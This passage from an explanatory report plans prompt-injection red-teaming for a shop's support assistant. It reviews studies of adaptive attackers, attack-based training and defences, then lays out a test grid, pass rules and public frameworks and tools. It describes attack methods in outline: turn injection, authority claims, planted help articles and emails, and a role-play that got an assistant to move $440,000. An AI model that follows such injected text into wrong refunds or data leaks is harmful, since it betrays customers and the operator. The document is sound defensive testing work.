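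Even the lowest R can overstate the assistant's robustness, because an attacker can use different classes in different scenarios. If one class breaks half of the scenarios and another breaks the other half, an attacker who uses both can break all of them.

Damianakis and Psounis cite an example from Google DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. An adaptive attacker had 150 attempts at each scenario against an earlier model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the model withstood the attacks in 60% of scenarios. When the attacker could use only turn injection, which imitates the turns of a conversation, the model withstood them in only 36%. The unrestricted attacker could also have used turn injection but used it less effectively, so the 60% partly reflected the limits of its search.

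A stronger attacker can have a similar effect. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) attacked Google's models with teams of AI agents that shared notes on what they had tried. The attackers' goals were harmless tool calls unrelated to the user's task, and Google's extra protections around the models were off. After 150 attempts, Gemini 3.8 Flash was still uncompromised in 77% of 100 scenarios against one attacker model, but in only 34% against the strongest, Gemini 4 Argon. In another run, Argon started with no stored strategies but could save ones that worked and reuse them in later scenarios. The target then stayed uncompromised in 5% of scenarios, compared with 35% when Argon couldn't save strategies.

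Gemini 4 Argon survived every scenario against three weaker Gemini attackers, but only 87% when Argon was also the attacker. With the budget raised from 150 attempts to 320, it survived 66%. All of these survival rates, including the perfect score, are upper limits, because a better attacker or an untried technique could lower them.

### A higher success rate can mean fewer weaknesses found

Damianakis and Psounis compared two versions of AutoPI with two rival attackers on AgentDojo, using the open model Qwen3.6-35B as the target. The success rates in the table are for equal amounts of compute, but the technique counts for the rival attackers come from longer runs.

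| Attacker | Scenarios broken | Techniques that worked, of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Climbing the Hill, an attacker model trained by trial and error | 84.1% | 21 |
| AutoPI, rewriting one known injection | 68.2% | 20 |
| PIMiner, which learns a library of strategies in advance | 57.3% | 22 |
| AutoPI, trying every sub-technique | 42.9% | 31 |

The attacker that broke the fewest scenarios also found the most techniques that worked. Over 99% of Climbing the Hill's successes included a claim of authority, so its 84.1% success rate is a good reason to worry about such claims but little evidence of how the model handles other techniques.

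The comparison somewhat favours AutoPI because the taxonomy that guides its search is also used for scoring. To reduce this effect, Damianakis and Psounis had another model label every successful injection with the attacker's identity hidden. They also compared the attackers at 98 successes each. AutoPI's full sweep then covered 22.9 techniques on average and PIMiner 20.4, a much smaller lead than 31 to 22. On a measure of variety that didn't use the taxonomy, PIMiner matched or beat AutoPI over the full set of scenarios.

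The results against Claude Haiku 5.5, a more robust target, are less informative. The paper's abstract reports success rates 20% to 50% higher than those of rival attackers, but AutoPI broke only 6 of 97 scenarios and two of its rivals broke 5. The third rival attempted 57 scenarios and broke 4, while AutoPI broke 6 of the same 57.

ASPIRE, a program from researchers at Google and Michigan State University, provides a second example. He, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *ASPIRE*, define a vulnerability as a combination of a consequence, an injection method and a place where the attacker plants the text. ASPIRE has two parts, one that looks for new combinations and one that develops promising ones. The researchers ran each part alone and then both together:

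| Search | Tests that succeeded | Different vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|
| Developing promising attacks only | 45.5% | 24 |
| Looking for new ones only | 40.0% | 81 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 |

Judging the first two searches by success rate would favor the one that found less than a third as many vulnerabilities. That search found fewer partly because it could use only the candidates that ASPIRE had listed before testing began. The count also depends on how a vulnerability is defined. If the same fake status message redirects a refund both when placed in an email and when placed in a delivery note, ASPIRE counts two vulnerabilities, while AutoPI would count one technique.

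Defences can also rank differently on the two measures. In ASPIRE's tests on AgentDojo, the filter PIGuard lowered the attack success rate from 52.4% to 42.0%, while MELON, which compares two runs of the agent, lowered it only to 51.0%. But MELON removed 18.8% of the distinct vulnerabilities and PIGuard 12.5%, according to Damianakis and Psounis's account of the study. Neither reduced the number of injection methods that worked at least once.

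### Do more attacks make better training data?

Developers train models on the attacks that their red teams find. If many of those attacks are variations on one trick, the model may learn little from a larger collection. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the collections of two automated attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, which both learn by trial and error. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, PISmith succeeded in 69% of 560 training scenarios and collected 7,132 working injections, compared with 33% and 4,282 for RL-Hammer.

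The researchers trained separate copies of the model on each collection in two ways. One method rewarded the model for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. The other taught it to copy what the original model did without an injection. They repeated this with Llama 3.1 8B, then attacked each trained model in 40 new scenarios from AgentDojo. The table shows in how many scenarios the most successful of three attacks not used in training worked.

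| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reward | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, copying | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reward | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, copying | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |

PISmith's larger collection of attacks produced the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups, but three of the four differences amount to only one or two scenarios. The other difference is 19 against 11, and a rough calculation suggests that chance would produce a gap this large about one time in ten if the two models were equally robust. For Llama, PISmith's collection was only slightly larger than RL-Hammer's, at 1,783 attacks to 1,671, so those results are little evidence about the effect of size. For Qwen, the collections differed greatly in size, and the larger one produced the weaker defence in one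 comparison and the stronger defence in the other. The study is better evidence that extra attacks don't guarantee a stronger defence than that they make it weaker.

Some of the resistance may also come from models becoming less capable, since a model that seldom finishes any task is also less likely to finish an attacker's. After learning by copying, Llama completed about 16% of harmless tasks, down from 40%.

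He, Wang and colleagues tested whether the attackers kept using the same strategies. They had a language model describe how each injection redirected the agent, leaving out details such as account numbers, and reduced the descriptions to a list of basic strategies. They then scored, from 0 to 1, how well that list explained a set of unfamiliar attacks. On Qwen, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stopped rising or fell slightly after the early rounds. Both attackers kept finding injections that worked, but these added little to the range of strategies.

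The researchers' own system, PIPETTE, gives its attacker an extra reward for a strategy that isn't on the list yet:

extra reward = success × (1 − how well known strategies explain the attack)

Success is scored as 1 or 0, so strange text that doesn't work scores 0. A reworded version of a familiar trick also scores 0. PIPETTE's score reached about 0.60 on Qwen. Adaptive attacks on AgentDojo succeeded between 0% and 10% of the time across three models trained with PIPETTE. PIPETTE also trains the defending model differently, so this result alone doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the variety of the attacks.

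*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) also concludes that training on attacks leaves a model fragile when the examples cover too few strategies. In one of its experiments, which Damianakis and Psounis summarise, the researchers added automatically generated attacks to a model's training data, most of them built on two templates. The success rate of an unfamiliar kind of attack rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

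## How should a team divide its tests across a real system?

No team can try every technique at every entry point, so the shop has to choose. It can plan its tests in seven steps:

1. List the entry points and who can write to each.
2. List the worst things that could happen.
3. Cross the two lists to make a grid, with one cell for each combination.
4. Strike out the combinations that can't happen or would add nothing.
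5. Rank the rest by how bad the consequence is and how easily an attacker could cause it.
6. Give each cell a method and a number of attempts.
7. Decide what result counts as a pass before running anything.

*AI security testing*, a guide from the nonprofit software security foundation OWASP, recommends a similar plan. Testers should list the system's tools, data sources and inputs, set a minimum coverage in advance, and report anything they left untested as a finding.

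### The shop's plan

Suppose the finished assistant works like this:

- In a chat with a customer, it answers from the help collection and can look up and refund that customer's own orders. The chat window shows only plain text, and the collection contains nothing private. The software cuts off any customer who uses up a daily allowance of tokens.
- For employees, it handles the support mailbox. Each email gets a new session, in which the assistant can look up any order, issue refunds and reply to the sender. It doesn't search the help collection.
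- Refunds of up to $50 go automatically to the card that paid, and the shop doesn't ask for such cheap items back. Larger refunds wait for a manager.
- A delivery company's server supplies a tool for tracking parcels.

The shop then has six entry points:

| Entry point | Who can write to it |
|---|---|
| Message box | Any customer; employees |
| Pasted text | Anyone whose text a customer or employee pastes into the message box |
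| Help collection | Employees, suppliers, customers who post reviews |
| Emails | Anyone |
| Delivery notes | Any customer, in their own orders |
| Tracking tool | The delivery company, through the tool's description and results |

Van Tuyl suggests finding the worst consequences by asking what the assistant can read, what it can do, and what happens when someone abuses that access. The shop settles on five consequences: a wrong refund, a leak of private details, false or dangerous advice to a customer, help with a harmful request, and disruption, including a runaway computing bill.

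That makes 30 combinations, and the shop can strike out eight. Five involve getting harmful text through a route other than the message box, and a user who wants that text can ask for it there. A planted help article can't leak data to a stranger, because customer chats open only the customer's own orders and can't send messages out. Emails and delivery notes can't spread bad advice, because only the attacker would read it. If the assistant handled a whole morning's emails in one session, one email could change the replies to others, so the shop would have to put bad advice spread by email back into the grid.

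The shop has a budget of 3,000 runs, each a single attempt from first message to final reply. It gives a cell 250 runs if the harm is serious and the attacker could cause it without help. A cell gets 100 if the attacker needs help, for instance from an employee who pastes in an email, or if the harm is milder but easy to cause. The rest get 50, including planted reviews that trigger refunds to other customers, which wouldn't benefit the attacker. Leaks rank as serious partly because nobody can undo them, and reversibility is one of the factors OWASP recommends for judging severity.

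| | Wrong refund | Leak | Bad advice | Harmful text | Disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message box | 250 | Fixed check | 250 | 100 | Fixed check |
| Pasted text | 100 | 100 | 50 | – | 50 |
| Help collection | 50 | – | 250 | – | 100 |
| Emails | 250 | 250 | – | – | 100 |
| Delivery notes | 250 | 250 | – | – | 50 |
| Tracking tool | 50 | 100 | 50 | – | 50 |

These add up to 2,700. The other 300 runs are ordinary requests, to check that the assistant still does its job.

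In most cells, each scenario gets ten attempts, so 250 runs cover 25 scenarios. The attacker model could try each of the six classes in Damianakis and Psounis's taxonomy once, then use the last four attempts to improve whichever came closest to succeeding. If it also rotates the techniques within each class, a cell with 25 scenarios will include all 34 of the taxonomy's techniques at least three times. A cell with five scenarios can include at most 27 of them in the first six attempts at each scenario.

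Bad advice through the message box works differently, because there may be no attacker. The shop asks 250 different customer questions once each.

The pass rules depend mainly on the consequence:

| Consequence | Runs | What counts as a failure | Pass rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refund | 950 | Payment records show a refund that the shop's policy doesn't allow | None above $50 without approval, and none to another card; others in at most 4% of a cell's scenarios |
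| Leak | 700 | A made-up code from one customer's order reaches someone else | None in any run |
| Bad advice | 600 | The reply endorses a false claim or could get someone hurt | No dangerous advice in any run; other false claims in at most 4% of a cell's scenarios or questions |
| Harmful text | 100 | The reply gives real help with a forbidden request | None in any run |
| Disruption | 350 | The assistant can't answer a question it could answer before, or exceeds its spending limit | It still answers at least 90% of those questions and never exceeds the limit |
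| Ordinary requests | 300 | The assistant does the task wrongly or not at all | At least 285 done correctly |

These thresholds are invented, and another shop might choose different ones. The shop can tolerate a few small refunds that weren't due, because they cost little, but it can't tolerate telling a customer to disable a heater's safety cut-off. Even 250 runs without a leak would be consistent with a true leak rate of up to about 1.2% against similar attacks. OWASP warns against dismissing severe outcomes just because they are rare.

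### Choosing between a fixed check, an attacker and a person

A fixed check suits cells where ordinary code decides the outcome. To check whether one customer can see another's order, the tester logs in as the first customer and requests the second customer's order directly from the order system. This doesn't involve the model, so it uses none of the 3,000 runs. A few dozen calls can cover every kind of order. The tester can also send the payment system requests for a $51 refund and a refund to the wrong card. OWASP recommends testing tool calls this way because a rule that exists only in the system prompt can't be enforced against an injection.

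The shop should run these checks first, under normal conditions. If the order system returns other customers' records to anyone who requests them, the shop needs to fix that before running any tests that try to make the model request them.

An adaptive attacker suits cells where the model's judgement is the main protection. For example, no rule in the payment system can check whether a customer's $40 kettle arrived broken, so the assistant has to decide. A fraudster will keep rewording the story, and a fixed list of attacks would miss that.

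The team needs people where a program would judge poorly or where a person is part of the defence. Someone who knows heaters should read every answer about safety, since a judge model could miss one dangerous step in a long reply. Managers also need testing, because they approve the larger refunds. OWASP suggests checking whether urgency, confusion or fatigue from approving many requests can lead someone to approve a bad one. The shop could add 20 invented refund requests, including some fraudulent ones, to a manager's normal queue and count how many of the fraudulent ones the manager approves.

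### The grid for the earlier versions

The chat-only assistant needs tests in five of the 22 cells: bad advice, harmful text and disruption through the message box, and bad advice and disruption through pasted text. It can't issue a refund, so a false promise of one counts as bad advice. These five cells take 450 runs and one fixed check, with the same number of runs per cell as before. The help collection adds two cells, for bad advice and disruption, and raises the total to 800 runs. The tools add the other 15 cells and 1,900 runs.

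The shop can't reuse its results for the original five cells after a rebuild. An and colleagues found that harmless documents alone made several models less safe, so the shop needs to repeat the 100 harmful text runs with help articles in the input, and again with the tools connected.

### Testing the parts and the whole

A component test exercises one part of the system, such as the search step or the refund tool. An end-to-end test sends an attack as a real attacker would and follows it to the final result. The guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute similarly has separate steps for red-teaming individual prompts and the entire system.

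Suppose the assistant sends the attacker a code from another customer's order in 5 of the 250 runs for leaks by email. The shop now knows that the leak is real but not which part to fix. A component test of the order tool shows that it will open any order during an email session. The shop could try to make the model more resistant or limit the tool to orders placed by the person who sent the email. As long as the software can verify the sender, the limit will stop this leak whatever the model does. The shop can use a fixed check to confirm that the limit works, then repeat the 250 runs.

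A component can also fail without causing harm. For example, the model may request wrong refunds, but the payment system rejects them all. An end-to-end test shows that the shop loses nothing, while testing the model on its own shows how heavily the shop depends on the payment system to block those refunds.

Some component failures, such as a search step that returns another customer's documents, matter even when the end-to-end test passes. When testers plant a document, OWASP advises them to add it through the real import process and check that it appears in the search results before testing how the model responds. Otherwise, a clean result might only mean that the document never reached the model.

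End-to-end tests also catch mistakes in how the parts fit together. Bahmad's sample code includes a check for planted instructions in retrieved passages, but the check runs after the call to the model. It would work correctly if tested alone. In a system that only answers questions, the check could still block the reply, but an agent that acts during the call might already have issued a refund.

### When to test again

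| Change | What to run again |
|---|---|
| New model or system prompt | Every cell with runs, and the ordinary requests |
| New tool | Every consequence the tool makes possible, from every entry point; a new row if another company supplies the tool |
| New document source | The help collection row, with documents from each new group of writers; the leak cell too if any documents are private |
| Wider permission | The whole column for the consequence it affects, the fixed checks, and any combination struck out because of the old limit |
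| Saved memory | A new row, with tests that last at least two sessions |
| New filter | The cells it should protect, with an attacker that can adapt to it, and the ordinary requests |

If the shop raised the automatic refund limit from $50 to $500, it would have to repeat the 950 refund runs. Letting the chat window display images could let planted articles leak data, as in EchoLeak, so the shop would have to test a combination it had excluded. Switching to a new model would mean repeating all 3,000 runs, but not the fixed checks on the order and payment systems, which don't involve the model.

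Full reruns are expensive, so the shop can replay its past successful attacks before each small release. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual*, says the manual recommends adding successful attacks to a team's automated tests. The shop has a reason to stop the release if an old attack works again. Even if they all fail, new attacks may still succeed, as Hu and colleagues' retrained attackers did.

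### What the public frameworks ask for

The best-known frameworks help a team fill in the grid, but none specifies how many attempts each cell needs or what failure rate is acceptable.

| Framework | What it provides | Cells it leaves thin |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's list for language model applications | Ten ranked risks, with ways to reduce them | Tool descriptions and messages between agents |
| OWASP's list for agentic applications | Ten risks for systems that plan and act | Harmful text; running costs |
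| MITRE ATLAS | A catalogue of attack techniques and real cases | Honest requests that go wrong |
| NIST's taxonomy of attacks | Attacks sorted by the attacker's goal, knowledge and access | Failures specific to one product's tools; honest mistakes |
| NIST's guidance on agent hijacking | Advice on measuring indirect prompt injection | Message box; false help articles; disruption |

#### OWASP's two lists

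OWASP (2026) published its current list of risks for language model applications in August. Prompt injection is first, followed by disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency, which means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than it needs. The shop's assistant needs both this list and the separate one for agents, which OWASP (2025) released the previous December. The first covers models used as components of an application, and the second covers models that act, with tools and memory.

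OWASP's list of risks for agentic applications includes goal hijacking, memory poisoning and insecure communication between agents, according to FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. *OWASP Just Released Its First Top 10 for Agentic AI*, by Straiker, a company that sells agent security, describes how a hijacked goal can lead to misuse of a tool, after which the error spreads and people miss it because they trust the agent's confident reply. Testing each risk separately could miss such a chain, which is another reason for end-to-end tests.

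For the 2026 application list, OWASP compared expert opinion with incident records for the first time. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by the security vendor Invicti, reports that OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and could classify 6,639 of them. A practitioner vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter.

Prompt injection came top in the vote but would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP thinks few successful attacks reach the databases because companies work hard to stop them. Attackers may also have used it rarely so far, or victims may not have recognised it, and a count of incidents can't distinguish between these explanations. Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top on incidents, and finished seventh. Its high incident ranking supports spending 250 of the shop's runs on ordinary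 questions with no attacker.

#### MITRE ATLAS

Several techniques in ATLAS, which comes from the US nonprofit research organisation MITRE, match rows in the shop's grid. *RAG Poisoning* covers planted help articles, whether they contain false facts or hidden instructions. *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* covers text that an agent's tools will fetch, such as emails and delivery notes, and *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* covers changes to the tracking tool itself.

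Arpashree's *MITRE ATLAS for Agentic AI* correctly says that ATLAS has no technique named for the Model Context Protocol, but ATLAS's definition of tool poisoning explicitly mentions tools connected through the protocol. Arpashree also points out that a team that doesn't know which agents and servers it has will test only the ones it remembers.

ATLAS can also help with ranking, because it gives each technique a maturity label. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) explains that a technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a red-team exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" if a real attacker has used it. The shop could give extra runs to "realized" techniques, but a new technique may lack that label only because nobody has caught an attacker using it. The catalogue also changes quickly. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*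 (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that one project added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, and that ATLAS now has monthly releases.

#### NIST

NIST's taxonomy, last revised in March 2025, sorts attacks on generative AI by four goals: disrupting the service, corrupting its outputs or behaviour, extracting private information, and enabling misuse. These closely match the shop's columns, though wrong refunds and bad advice both fall under the second goal. The taxonomy is most useful for checking that the shop hasn't missed a type of consequence.

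NIST's January 2025 guidance on agent hijacking is closer to a test method. Its researchers attacked an agent in AgentDojo that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. New attacks developed for that model raised the success rate from 11% to 81%, and trying each attack 25 times instead of once raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. The researchers recommend adaptive attacks, repeated attempts and separate results for each harmful task. The shop's plan follows this advice in the email and delivery note rows, but the guidance barely covers customers who lie in the message box.

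### Which tools can run the tests?

Four open-source tools can run much of the plan. The descriptions in the table's third column come from Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026), which compares the tools' documentation without testing the tools.

| Tool | Maker | What it suits | Where the shop might use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak | NVIDIA | Scanning a model for jailbreaks, injection and leaks | Harmful text through the message box |
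| PyRIT | Microsoft | Scripting attacks that last several turns | Customers who argue for a refund they aren't due |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | Testing a whole application on every release | Replays of old attacks, ordinary requests and, with some setting up, planted articles |
| Inspect | UK AI Security Institute | Evaluating models and agents | Emails and delivery notes in a simulated copy of the shop |

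Promptfoo is now part of OpenAI, so a team that uses it to test an OpenAI model is using the supplier's own tool, though anyone can inspect the code. A 2024 comparison in OWASP's guide lists PyRIT and garak as covering only direct prompt injection, and Promptfoo as covering only indirect. All three have had new releases since, so a team should check the current documentation.

None of these tools includes the shop's refund policy, so someone still has to write code that compares the payment records with the policy after each run to determine whether a refund attack has succeeded.

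### Can a finished table give false assurance?

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer and colleagues criticised how companies and governments used the term. Exercises called red-teaming differed in their purpose, what they tested, who took part and what happened afterwards. They thought red-teaming could be useful, but warned that presenting it as an answer to every risk came close to "security theater". Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, also notes in *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* that there is no single way to do it.

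Palo Alto Networks' *Beyond Jailbreaks* (2026) shows how a red-team score can mislead. The company tested a financial assistant that could query a database and withdraw customers' money. A scan with a standard library of attacks gave it a risk score of 11 out of 100, which counts as low. All attempts to get harmful content failed, though every attempt to extract the system prompt succeeded and about 20% of prompt injections worked. The scan included no attacks written for the assistant's own tools.

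The company then used its own product, which questioned the assistant about its tools before attacking it. On the fifth attempt, a role-play about a film got the assistant to change the balances of 88 wallets, moving $440,000 in total. Another attack revealed three users' financial records. The new score was 71.

Palo Alto Networks sells that product, built the assistant it attacked, and calculated both scores, so the gap between 11 and 71 is weak evidence of how much better the product is. The second scan also had two advantages, knowledge of the tools and repeated adaptive attempts, which the company didn't test separately. Still, logs of the changed balances support the company's account of the weakness. A tester could probably have found the underlying fault without either scan, by sending the database tool a request for another user's records.

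A written grid would have let a manager see the gaps here, because the standard scan would have filled the cell for harmful text and left those for theft and leaks mostly empty. The grid also answers part of Feffer and colleagues' criticism, because it shows readers what the team tested, how many times, and what it had agreed to count as a pass.

A weak attacker and a strong one can both use 250 runs and get very different results, as the two versions of Shade did against Opus 5, so the number of runs doesn't show how good the attacker was. The shop should record which attacker it used in each cell and try that attacker on a deliberately weakened copy of the assistant. If the attacker can't break even the weakened copy, its failure to break the real assistant is little evidence that the assistant is secure.

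The grid also omits any entry point that nobody thought of. If an employee has connected the assistant to a shared calendar without telling the testers, the grid will have no row for it, and so no empty cell to show that it hasn't been tested. Someone who didn't write the plan should compare the grid's entry points with the logs of what the assistant actually reads.

A team can also fill in a grid and not act on the results. Under pressure to launch, it could loosen a pass rule after seeing a failure, or strike out an awkward cell as impossible. The shop can make this harder by dating the rules, recording why each combination was struck out, and naming one person outside the project who can delay the launch if a cell fails.
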